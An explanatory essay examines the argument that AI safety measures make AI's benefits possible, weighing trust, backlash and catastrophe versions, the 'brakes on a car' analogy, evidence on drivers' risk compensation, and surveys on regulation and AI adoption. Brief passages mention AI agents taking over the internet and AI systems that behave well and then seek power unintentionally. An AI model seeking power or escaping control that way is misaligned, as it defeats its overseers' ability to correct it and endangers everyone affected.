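# Presenting AI Safety Measures as the Condition for AI's Benefits

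## What does it mean to say that AI's benefits depend on safety measures?

Safety measures for artificial intelligence (AI) are technical safeguards, company policies and laws meant to reduce harm from AI. A technical safeguard might be a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon. A company policy might be a developer's promise to run certain tests before releasing a model, and a law might require those tests and fine developers that skip them. Critics of these measures, especially of laws, argue that they slow innovation and delay the benefits AI could bring to medicine, science and the economy. Supporters often reply that the protection justifies slower progress. Some officials, researchers and AI developers argue instead that safety measures make AI's benefits possible, much as brakes let a driver go fast.

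To say that AI's benefits depend on safety measures is to make a causal claim that without adequate measures, the benefits will not arrive, or will arrive later and in smaller amounts. This is much stronger than the claim that safety and benefits can coexist, and many of the best-known statements on the subject support only the weaker claim. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, contends that well-designed regulation can deliver both safety and innovation, but concedes that badly designed regulation causes harmful drag. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls the opposition between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy and cites aviation, where stricter rules contributed to a more than thousandfold improvement in safety.

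Kamala Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, made the same kind of statement at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023. She rejected "the false choice that suggests we can either protect the public or advance innovation" and said that the country could and must do both. She had made the same point that July to consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders, according to The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023). A listener can agree with this and still believe that AI would bring just as many benefits without safety measures. To show that the benefits depend on safety measures, an advocate has to name a mechanism. Advocates use three, which differ enough that evidence for one may not support another.

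### Trust, backlash and catastrophe

On the trust version of the claim, people and organisations will not use AI widely until they trust it, and safety measures earn that trust. Elizabeth Kelly made this argument in July 2024, when she was director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models and wrote guidance for developers. At a public event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the host, Gregory Allen, asked her about people who think that being safe means slowing AI down. She answered, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation" (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). She had said nearly the same at an industry conference on 26 June, and Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024) reported that she presented it as the firm belief of the Biden administration.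 Allen compared the problem to selling electric cars, saying that far fewer people would buy one if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames.

Kelly's sentence has three causal steps, and each can fail separately. People may never hear that a model passed its tests, or may hear and not care. They may use a system they distrust because it is convenient or their employer requires it. Adoption may spread existing products without producing much that is new. Trust can also rise when safety has not. Thilo Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, reviewed 21 major sets of ethics guidelines for AI and warned that an organisation can use ethics to calm public criticism while continuing the practices being criticised. If reassurance alone is enough to get people to adopt a product, adoption depends on reassurance rather than safety. Allen's car example avoids this problem because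 a burning car is hard to hide, but a faulty automated decision about somebody's health insurance is much easier to miss.

The trust version also depends on how much people already trust AI. In *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech he gave as Australia's assistant minister for the digital economy, Andrew Charlton said that the trade-off between regulation and innovation is smaller than people might think at this stage of AI's development. His reason was that public trust in AI is low, and that a shortage of trust threatens Australia's success with AI more than any shortage of talent, capital or energy. By the same reasoning, safety measures would do less to increase adoption in a country where people already trusted AI, or of a product they already trusted.

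In the backlash version, an AI system causes a serious accident, and the reaction from the public and politicians holds back useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Safety measures protect the benefits by preventing the accident. Kelly also made this argument in the same conversation, saying that companies have a real incentive to get safety right because something going wrong can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation. In a speech published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, the speaker repeated the trust chain and added that safety also averts the risk of "overly burdensome regulation" that could stifle the industry.

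A safeguard that prevents a disaster protects adoption just as well if the public never hears about it. But the Commerce speech counts strict regulation as part of the damage, so the backlash version supports technical safeguards, voluntary standards and light rules more readily than demanding laws. Kelly's institute had no regulatory powers, and Allen pressed her on why the government needed to be involved if companies already had reason to be careful. She replied that the stakes were very high, that government had national security expertise that companies lacked, and that competing standards from different laboratories called for a single best one. She could also have argued for rules that bind every company, because restrictions after an accident fall on the whole industry. A careless company then bears only part of the consequences of its own failure, and careful companies can suffer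 for it too.

The catastrophe version of the argument is that some accidents would be so destructive that few people, or none, would be left to enjoy AI's benefits, so it does not rely on public opinion. In London, Harris mentioned AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons as threats that could endanger the existence of humanity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but also that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He used the contrast to call for slower growth in AI's capabilities, with the stated aim of keeping AI safe while still achieving its benefits.

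A little arithmetic shows how this version works. Let *B* be the value of AI's benefits if no catastrophe happens, let the benefits be worth nothing if one does, and let *p* be the probability of catastrophe. The expected benefit is then (1 − *p*)*B*. Suppose a safety measure lowers the probability to *q* but, through delay and expense, uses up a fraction *c* of the benefits. The expected benefit becomes (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)*B*, which is larger than before whenever

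*c* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

In an invented example, a measure cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent but slows AI down. It still raises expected benefits if the slowdown loses less than about 5.3 percent of the benefits AI would bring without a catastrophe. So a trade-off between safety and speed does not refute the catastrophe version. The disagreement is then about the sizes of *p*, *q* and *c*, which are much harder to measure than trust or adoption because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count.

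Speakers switch between the versions of the claim, as Kelly did, and use them to defend different measures. Kelly was defending voluntary testing and guidance, Charlton a testing institute backed by existing law, and Amodei a programme that runs from company commitments to international agreements. A finding that people trust tested products more would support Kelly's and Charlton's cases but do very little to support Amodei's.

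### Five ways to present one proposal

Whether the claim is sound is a separate question from how well it persuades, and studying persuasion requires knowing exactly what a message contains. There are at least five ways an advocate, an opponent or a pollster can present a law that requires independent testing of powerful AI models before release. The examples below use the same benefit and the same danger where possible, so that they differ mainly in how they connect the law, the benefit and the danger.

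| Kind of message | What it contains | The testing law, put that way |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-only | AI's dangers, no benefits | "AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The law should require independent testing of powerful models before release." |
| Benefit-only | AI's benefits, no dangers | "AI could help scientists find new medicines. Independent testing before release should be part of how we bring in powerful models." |
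| Paired | Benefits and dangers, with no dependence between them | "AI could help scientists find new medicines, and it could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The law should require independent testing before release." |
| Precondition | Safety measures as what makes the benefits possible | "AI could help scientists find new medicines, but doctors and patients will use them only if they trust the AI behind them. Independent testing before release is how we get those medicines." |
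| Trade-off | Safety set against innovation or speed | "Independent testing before release could keep a biological weapon out of terrorists' hands, but it would delay new medicines. We have to decide which matters more." |

The precondition message in the table relies on trust. A backlash message would warn that one disaster with an untested model could lead to a ban on medical AI, and a catastrophe message would say that people killed in an engineered epidemic can't benefit from new medicines. Both mention a danger, which the trust message doesn't need to do. Studies of the precondition frame have usually tested only one of these three types of message, so their results may not apply to the others.

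Paired and precondition messages are easy to confuse because both mention AI's benefits while arguing for safety. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), Britain's technology secretary said that winning on AI means "seizing the opportunities, dealing with the risks". This is a paired message because it gives the government two jobs without making either depend on the other. Most of Harris's London speech has the same form, with AI's potential for "profound good" next to its potential for "profound harm". Her remark about the false choice goes further by denying that there is a trade-off, but it doesn't make safety a condition for the benefits. Kelly's chain and Charlton's speech are full precondition messages.

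The benefit-only message is an odd argument for testing because it gives the listener no reason to want any. It is useful mainly as a comparison, and it resembles much ordinary advertising for AI. Either side can use a trade-off message. A supporter of the testing law, for example, may be glad to ask whether a few months' delay matters more than an epidemic.

### What each kind of test can prove

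Researchers and campaigners study such messages with four main tools, and people often quote the results as if they were interchangeable.

In a survey experiment, each respondent reads a randomly assigned text, and everyone then answers the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so a difference in their average answers that is too large to be luck comes from the texts. Of the four methods, only this one is designed to show that a whole message changes what people say. If people who read the precondition message support the testing law more than people who read nothing, the cause could be the mention of medicines, the mention of testing, or the claim that the medicines depend on the testing. Only a comparison with the paired message can isolate the effect of that claim.

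Researchers also need the risk-only message as a baseline to test whether adding benefits to a warning raises support for regulation, and whether it makes people less worried about the danger, an effect known as dilution of concern. They have to ask about support and worry separately because a message could raise one while lowering the other.

Sample size also matters. With 1,000 people reading each text and opinion split about evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 4.4 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, a researcher needs close to 10,000 readers for each text. Small studies that report "no difference" between two messages have often ruled out only a large difference. Nearly all survey experiments also measure opinion minutes after a single reading, with no opponent replying. Researchers need a different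 design to test how long the effect lasts and whether it survives an opposing argument.

A conjoint experiment randomly varies the features of a proposal. For example, respondents might see two versions of a testing law side by side, which differ in who does the testing, how long it takes and what the fine is, and pick the one they prefer. After many such choices, the researcher can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's appeal, averaged over all the other features. This gives strong evidence about which law people would like, but only weak evidence about which argument would win them over, unless the argument is one of the features that vary.

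Dial tests come from political campaigning and advertising. People listen to a speech and turn a dial or move a slider to show how much they like what they hear, and the researcher plots the average second by second. Speechwriters can use the plot to see, for example, that approval rose at "new medicines" and fell at "regulation", but it cannot show that the speech changed anybody's mind. The usual dial test has no comparison group, and people rate each sentence just after hearing the ones before it.

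Opinion polls often use forced-choice questions, which require respondents to choose between two statements, for example that government should make AI safe even if this slows progress, or that it should avoid slowing progress even if this leaves some risk. With a good sample, the answers describe how the public divides between those two statements at the time of the poll. But the format itself frames safety and progress as a trade-off. Respondents who think that safety measures speed progress up have no option that matches their view, and a small change in either statement can change the result. Harris's complaint about a false choice could also apply to the questionnaire. A forced-choice question can show how framing affects answers only if the pollster randomly varies the wording, which makes the poll a survey experiment.

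### The brakes comparison

The best-known image for the precondition claim, a car's brakes, is decades older than the debate about AI. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that certain restrictions on business protect long-run expansion more than they impede it. He considered this no more paradoxical than saying that cars travel faster than they otherwise would because they have brakes.

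Schumpeter was defending practices that many economists regarded as monopoly, including patents, secret processes, long-term contracts and even some price agreements between competitors. He was not writing about safety, and in his version of the comparison the driver is the firm, which applies the brake itself rather than having a regulator do it. He described capitalism as a "perennial gale of creative destruction" (quoted in Dallas Fed, 2001), in which new products and methods keep ruining established firms. A company that expects this will not invest in a new factory unless something protects the investment for a while. A restriction might therefore reduce output this year but increase it over twenty years. According to a discussion of his work on Econlib, an online economics library, Schumpeter thought the textbook model, with perfect competition as the ideal, was irrelevant.

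When people in the AI debate compare safety measures to a car's brakes, the brakes usually stand for government regulation. Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023) reports that Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science adviser, made this comparison to the Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference in July 2023. Critics of regulation were arguing that the race with China made it too risky to slow American companies down. Prabhakar said regulation is "sort of like having brakes on a car," and if it is well designed it "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control." She gave two examples of what she wanted to control, biological risks from AI and the arrest of an innocent Black man because of a facial recognition error. She also said that AI would not reach its full power until people trusted it. Fortune's account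 does not connect her with Schumpeter, and the comparison is obvious enough for people to arrive at it on their own.

Whether brakes really have this effect on drivers, and whether AI is enough like a car for the comparison to hold, are empirical questions. The image also has a rhetorical weakness, which shows up in later uses, because most people think of a brake as something that slows you down. Charlton, whose position in 2026 was close to Prabhakar's, reversed her image to defend it. Safety, he said, "is not the brake on the AI opportunity – it is the enabler."

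The ordinary meaning is the more useful one to opponents of regulation. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) summed up that September's quarrel over the pace of AI with the line "The people building the accelerator are asking for brakes" and added that President Trump suspected them of sabotaging the race. Trump answered them with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, expressed the same thought in other images when it warned against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy and promised to remove red tape.

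Other speakers in 2026 used the driving comparison differently. Moore (2026), in *Get the foundation right*, reported for the technology site TechRadar that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud computing business, argued that AI safety cannot rely on an "emergency brake". Garman wanted companies to get the foundation right and then deploy AI boldly. His conclusion is similar to Prabhakar's, but he treats the brake as a last resort for people who skipped the earlier work. Amodei returned to the theme in November with Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejected a halt to AI development but wrote that on the most treacherous stretch of the journey one has to steer well and also "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Amodei wants the brakes used, whereas Prabhakar valued them because having them lets a driver go faster.

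The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had long before raised a different worry, that the brakes might be far too weak for the vehicle. Beck is known for the idea of the "risk society", in which the harmful side effects of progress come to dominate politics. In the introduction to the collection *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, Beck (1991) compared the rules for the "rational" control of industrial destruction to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. He was thinking of nuclear, chemical, ecological and genetic hazards. He argued that nobody can confine these to one place, period or social group, trace them to a culprit under the existing rules of liability, or insure against them. He wanted to strengthen the controls by placing a heavier burden of proof on companies, reforming liability law, and putting independent critics on the expert committees.

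The line reached the AI debate in another form, which Hagendorff quoted from Beck's 1988 book *Gegengifte*. In that version, ethics plays the part of a bicycle brake. Hagendorff applied it to the AI guidelines that companies, governments and researchers had been publishing. He asked whether those guidelines affect the decisions of people who build AI systems and answered, "No, most often not." An advocate who tells the public that AI can go faster because it has brakes also implies that the brakes work, but in Hagendorff's assessment, many of the guidelines available in 2019 did not.

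## Do brakes really let cars go faster, and does the same hold for AI?

Prabhakar's remark that brakes let a car go faster sounds like a plain fact about driving. As an argument about AI it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A car with better brakes can go faster without becoming more dangerous.
2. Drivers use that freedom, and they are better off for it.
3. Safety measures do for AI what brakes do for cars.
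4. So better safety measures will speed up AI progress and bring larger benefits.

A car with a shorter stopping distance can go faster at the same risk. Whether drivers actually speed up is a separate question about behavior. If they do, they lose some of the protection the brakes provide, so an advocate who promises both faster travel and fewer accidents has to say how much of each to expect. The analogy with AI can fail even if the claims about cars are true. The argument also ignores the risk to people other than the driver.

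### A model of speed and braking

A small model with invented numbers makes these problems easier to see. Suppose that a driver who travels at speed *v* gains 10*v* from getting places sooner, and that the expected harm from accidents is *v*²/*s*, where *s* is the quality of the brakes. Doubling the quality of the brakes halves the harm at any given speed. The driver's net gain is

10*v* − *v*²/*s*,

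which is largest when a little more speed adds exactly as much harm as gain. That happens when 10 = 2*v*/*s*, so the best speed is *v* = 5*s*.

With ordinary brakes (*s* = 1) the driver goes at 5, and with better brakes (*s* = 2) at 10. If other people bear half the harm and the driver ignores their half, the driver weighs 10*v* against only *v*²/(2*s*) and chooses *v* = 10*s*, which is twice as fast with either set of brakes.

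| Situation | Speed | Gain | Total harm | Net gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brakes, driver bears all the harm | 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Better brakes, driver bears all the harm | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Better brakes, speed kept at 5 | 5 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary brakes, driver bears half the harm | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Better brakes, driver bears half the harm | 20 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
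| Better brakes, driver bears half the harm, speed limit of 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Prabhakar is right about a driver who bears all the harm, because better brakes raise both the driver's speed and the net gain. But total harm doubles from 25 to 50, whereas it would have fallen to 12.5 at the old speed. Speeds between 5 and about 7.1 would give both more travel and less harm, but this driver has no reason to stay in that range.

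When half the harm falls on other people, better brakes bring society no net benefit. The driver's net gain rises from 50 to 100, but the harm to others also rises from 50 to 100. With the new brakes and a speed limit of 10, the driver's net gain is 75 and the harm to others falls to 25. The driver would prefer this to the old brakes with no limit, but would most prefer the new brakes with no limit. A company in the same position could sincerely support safety research and still lobby against rules on what it may release.

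Brakes and speed limits do different jobs. Drivers brake when it suits them, while other people impose speed limits because they do not trust drivers to take the harm to others into account. Good brakes do not remove the case for a limit, since people who live near the road get nothing from them. In a debate in Germany, where long stretches of motorway have no general limit, the economists Stefan Bauernschuster and Christian Traxler argue that introducing one would reduce deaths and injuries and improve the health of millions of people who live nearby, according to the University of Passau's *Study on speed limits*.

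Most AI regulation resembles a speed limit. A law that requires independent testing before release makes developers wait until someone else is satisfied, and a fine punishes those who don't wait. Some rules work more like compulsory brakes. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems. A law that required AI developers to install filters or a way to shut a system down would be similar, because developers would still choose how fast to go.

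The brakes comparison supports equipment rules of this kind fairly directly. It is less useful for defending a licensing law, which requires the argument about harm to others instead. Its one sound connection to such a law is that it gives a reason to relax limits as safety research succeeds. In the model, the best speed limit is 5 with ordinary brakes and 10 with better ones, so a regulator can safely allow more speed once the brakes have improved. This also gives developers who want to move faster a reason to pay for the research.

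### What drivers did when their cars became safer

The idea that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risk is older than most car safety law. Gibson and Crooks wrote in 1938 that more efficient brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer" (quoted in Vrolix's 2006 research review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*). They thought that a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. Researchers now use the term "risk compensation" for taking more risk because a safety device has made an activity safer.

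The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea controversial in 1975. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths on American roads would have been 20 percent higher without compulsory safety devices. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, and compared that with the actual rate. His most confident result, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) reprints, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." The data suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but had also led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

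Peltzman's explanation resembles the model above. A safety device makes what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and carelessness, less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it. As Vrolix points out, this theory does not predict how much more. Drivers might give back a tenth of the added safety and still end up safer than before, or they might give back all of it. The finding that they gave back all of it was inferred from accident totals, not from observing drivers. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, published the same year, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence more cautiously, as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". He also recalled, in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that his research assistant at first found no benefit and that the behavioral response emerged on further investigation.

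Critics challenged Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations for the trend over time and found them unstable, a serious problem because his whole result depends on predicting what would have happened without regulation. It also objected that he had chosen some variables arbitrarily, omitted important factors, and made comparisons across places that disagreed with his comparisons over time. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, judged the conclusions unwarranted. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the safety standards of the late 1960s may have saved about 28,230 lives by 1974, though it had to assume that accident data from North Carolina held for the whole country.

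*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) was a larger test, using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. It linked the federal standards to some 37,000 fewer deaths. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, the people Peltzman expected to suffer. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some compensation in the trend over time, but the engineering effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it.

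The Munich taxi study is more useful for judging the brakes comparison, because it concerned brakes and the researchers could control who drove which cab. Anti-lock braking systems (ABS) stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, when ABS was still rare, and data on acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They were testing the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behavior to return to a target level of risk. On that theory, ABS should make no lasting difference to accidents.

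The cabs with ABS crashed about as often as those without it, or slightly more. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the system could do in certain conditions. Random assignment makes this much better evidence than Peltzman's. But the subjects were professional drivers in one city, who knew their cars well and had an obvious reason to finish each trip quickly.

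Burton, Delaney and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of ABS and Vehicle Stability Control Systems*, reviewed the crash research and concluded that ABS had little or no overall benefit, despite excellent results on test tracks. Cars with ABS hit other vehicles less often but ran off the road more often. One American comparison they cite found that the risk of death was 11 percent higher for people inside cars with ABS, while the risk of a crash fatal to somebody outside was 17 percent lower. Peltzman had described the opposite pattern, in which the people inside became safer and those outside were put at greater risk. The same research found that ABS cars had 3 percent more fatal crashes in their first years on the road and 4 percent fewer a few years later, perhaps because drivers learned how to use the brakes.

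Compensation is only one possible reason for the disappointing record. Another is that a driver with ABS can swerve around the car ahead and hit a tree, while a driver whose wheels lock tends to slide straight into the car. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) stationed laser speed guns and cameras on highway overpasses in Ohio to find out whether people with ABS drove faster. They recorded 9,968 license plates, matched 87 percent of them to vehicle records, and worked out which cars had ABS. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In a related national survey, 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS, so they could hardly have adapted their driving to it.

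Drivers can also take more risk without going faster. Burton and colleagues describe a study that filmed taxis on the way to Oslo airport. Drivers with ABS followed the car in front more closely, but their speed depended only on the time of day, which suggests that traffic determined it. Mazzae and colleagues describe a closed-course experiment in which drivers who had practiced hard braking with ABS drove faster than those with ordinary brakes. Drivers who had only heard an explanation of the system did not drive significantly faster.

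Outside traffic, the evidence for compensation is weaker still. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) surveyed systematic reviews of bicycle and ski helmets, circumcision and preventive drugs against HIV, and vaccination against the human papillomavirus, and reported no evidence that any of these increased risk-taking. In six randomized trials of face masks, people who wore masks did not wash their hands less often. Observational studies report compensation more often than experiments do, which is a reason for caution about the older literature. Some experiments have found compensation, however. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave volunteers either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap and told them it was only a mount for an eye tracker. Those who wore the helmet scored higher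 on laboratory measures of risk-taking, although there was nothing for it to protect them from.

No single percentage describes how much of a safety gain people usually lose. Later studies that find compensation mostly put the loss at less than half, and driver safety still lacks a robust synthesis, according to the 2020 survey. On this evidence, the model above exaggerates compensation. Its driver turned a possible 12.5 reduction in harm into an increase of 25, which is worse than anything Peltzman reported. Traffic, police and habit limit how fast real drivers go. If traffic stopped the driver in the model from going faster than 6, better brakes would reduce harm from 25 to 18, and the driver would lose 44 percent of the possible saving.

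This is mostly good news for road safety, but it weakens the slogan that brakes let cars go faster. If most drivers hardly change their behavior when their cars become safer, better brakes mainly save lives and do much less to make people drive faster. The slogan fits best where drivers respond to safer cars by going faster, which is also where the safety gain is smallest.

AI developers may well compensate more than ordinary drivers. James Hedlund reviewed compensation in a lecture to an injury prevention conference and thought it depended on four conditions, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists. People must be able to see the safety measure, believe that it works, have a motive to change their behavior, and have control over the situation. A developer knows exactly which safeguards a model has and usually has test results for them. It earns money by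 releasing the model sooner, and it chooses the release date. In these respects it resembles a Munich taxi driver more than a motorist in Ohio. However, all these studies are about individuals, and companies might behave differently.

### Where AI differs from a car

Car brakes work, and everybody knows how well, but nothing comparable exists for AI. Developers can train a model to refuse many dangerous requests and can monitor much of what it does, but nobody has a method that reliably controls the most advanced systems. Overestimating the brakes can wipe out the gain from driving. Suppose the driver in the model bears all the harm and believes the brakes have a quality of 2 when it is really 1. The driver goes at 10, the harm is 100, and the net gain falls from 25 to zero. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies Ralph Nader's criticism of the car industry to AI, warns of one way to make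 this mistake, which is that people easily confuse better performance with better safety. A model that misclassifies fewer objects is more accurate, but whether it hurts anyone also depends on the people, rules and equipment around it.

The best reply is that customers want AI they can control, so developers have to build brakes to sell the car. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) grants much of this, noting that developers may match their use of a system to the safety they have achieved and that a badly behaved system has little commercial value. Its greater concern is systems that behave well enough to be attractive and then seek power in ways nobody intended. Market pressure is good at fixing obvious failures but poor at fixing this kind, which resembles brakes that fail only at high speed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also cites a survey of machine learning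 experts in which 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The missing brakes do not refute the comparison, but they make it an argument for building brakes before going faster.

Road safety improved partly because researchers could study hundreds of thousands of crashes, but an AI failure that killed most of humanity would leave nobody to study it. The philosophy paper *AI Safety* (2024) argues that, under certain assumptions, safety measures make things worse. Its example is a rock climber who is going to fall. Chalk on her hands lets her climb higher first, so the fall kills her instead of bruising her. Similarly, a safety measure could keep an AI system working until it is powerful enough for its first serious failure to be catastrophic.

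The argument depends on the fall being certain, or nearly so. Suppose chalk cuts the climber's chance of falling from 100 percent to 10 percent but makes a fall 100 times as damaging. Her expected damage rises tenfold. If the chalk instead cuts the chance to half a percent, her expected damage is halved. A safety measure is worth having when it reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage, and nobody has good estimates of either factor for advanced AI. The climber can also use the chalk and stay low. The danger comes from her decision to keep climbing, so the example supports limits on capability better than it supports a case against safety measures. Many AI failures are also unlike a fatal fall, because a developer can correct or withdraw a faulty product.

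Competition between developers adds pressure that an ordinary commuter does not face. If the driver in the model is in a race and gains 20*v*, half of it taken from a rival, society still gains only 10*v*. Even if this driver bears all the harm, the driver chooses a speed of 10 with ordinary brakes and 20 with better ones, and the net gain for everyone is zero both times, just as when other people bore half the harm. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people react to racing in a similar way. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and players were more likely to continue with it after both sides had chosen it. The participants were members of the general public, mainly in South Africa and Poland, and the race was a simplified game, so the result shows a human tendency rather than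 how an AI company would decide.

A limit that binds all competitors is a more promising answer to worries about racing than Kelly's point that companies have their own reasons to get safety right. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* illustrates these reasons with Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes cost it an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. But Boeing had the same reason to be careful before the crashes, and it was not enough to prevent them. Under a shared limit, each company can slow down without falling behind, and companies that would resist a rule for themselves alone may accept one that also restricts their rivals.

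Finally, AI can harm people who never chose to use it. A patient may not know that software helped decide their insurance claim, and an epidemic engineered with AI could harm people who have never used it. *Unsafe at any AUC* emphasizes that present harms fall disproportionately on already marginalized communities. Cars also endanger pedestrians, but the driver usually shares some of the danger.

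But outsiders also benefit from AI. A medicine found by an AI model helps patients who have never used the model, and the model's developer collects only part of what the medicine is worth to them. If the driver receives half the gain and bears half the harm, the two distortions cancel out, and the driver again chooses the speeds that are best for everyone, 5 with ordinary brakes and 10 with better ones. The result for AI therefore depends on whether developers keep a larger share of the benefits than they bear of the harm. For everyday products the two shares may be close, and courts can bring them closer by making developers pay for the damage they cause. For a catastrophe the shares are far apart, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and a large enough disaster would leave no survivors to compensate.

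## Do safety rules lead to wider use of AI and faster progress?

If the trust version of the claim is right, people should use AI more once they know that rules protect them. Advocates mostly support this with surveys. The best-known figure comes from a survey of 3,513 people in Britain, which the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran in late 2024. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), 72 percent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. NatCen, which supplied the survey panel, says this view was widely shared across the political spectrum.

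Staff at the institute draw a stronger conclusion. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, argues that AI must be "safe before sale" for the public to have confidence in it and for companies and governments to deploy it. Her colleague Nuala Polo told the news site TechRound that people who do not trust government policy to protect them "are less likely to adopt new technologies." The survey did not test that, because respondents only ticked as many items as they liked on a list of things that might make them more comfortable. Forty percent of respondents, or about two-thirds of those who had heard of such systems, had already used ChatGPT or something similar, although the country had no comprehensive AI law.

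In mid-2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, and the pollster Ipsos asked 3,727 British adults what kept them from using generative AI. The institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) reports that the most common answer, at 38 percent, was a lack of trust in the content AI produces. These people doubt whether AI's answers are true, and testing a model for help with biological weapons would not make its tax advice more accurate. The survey is therefore weak support for Kelly's argument that safety leads to trust and trust leads to adoption. Younger people named this barrier more often than older people did, although they are more favorable to AI overall. The institute also claims that regulation would make people more comfortable, but it relies on the same 72 percent, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

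### When use rises and trust falls

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a much larger study, with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 83 percent would be more willing to trust an AI system if it came with assurances such as monitoring, human oversight and laws. Assurance by an independent third party, the measure closest to a law on independent testing, came last at 74 percent. But 83 percent knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. In the Czech Republic, where the European Union's AI Act applies, only 5 percent knew of any. A law cannot directly reassure people who have never heard of it, though it might still make products better.

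People who thought the existing rules were adequate were more likely to trust AI (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match) and to use it (0.45). However, people can think the rules are adequate without living under strict ones. In India, which had no comparable act, 73 percent considered the safeguards sufficient, while in Germany and France a third or fewer did. High earners were far more likely than low earners to call existing regulation sufficient (69 against 28 percent), and less likely to think AI needed regulating. People who already like AI may simply see less wrong with the rules, which would produce these correlations even if the rules did not increase trust.

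In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI for work rose from 54 to 67 percent by 2024. Average trust in AI at work fell slightly over the same period, with a meaningful drop in 10 of the countries. Growing trust therefore cannot explain the increase in use, though use might have grown faster if trust had not fallen. Across all 47 countries, 27 percent of employees never used AI at work. Of these, 58 percent said it was not helpful or needed for their job, and only 12 percent said they did not trust it. The latter group is about 3 percent of all employees, so a rule that removed every such doubt would add few new users. It might do more to persuade existing users to use AI for more important work.

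These surveys are better evidence of what people will accept than of what they will use. For example, the AI Policy Institute found that guardrails make data centers more acceptable. Acceptance matters a great deal when a project needs voters' consent, but a company needs only customers, not voters' consent, to offer a chatbot.

### What happens when people are told that a system is safe

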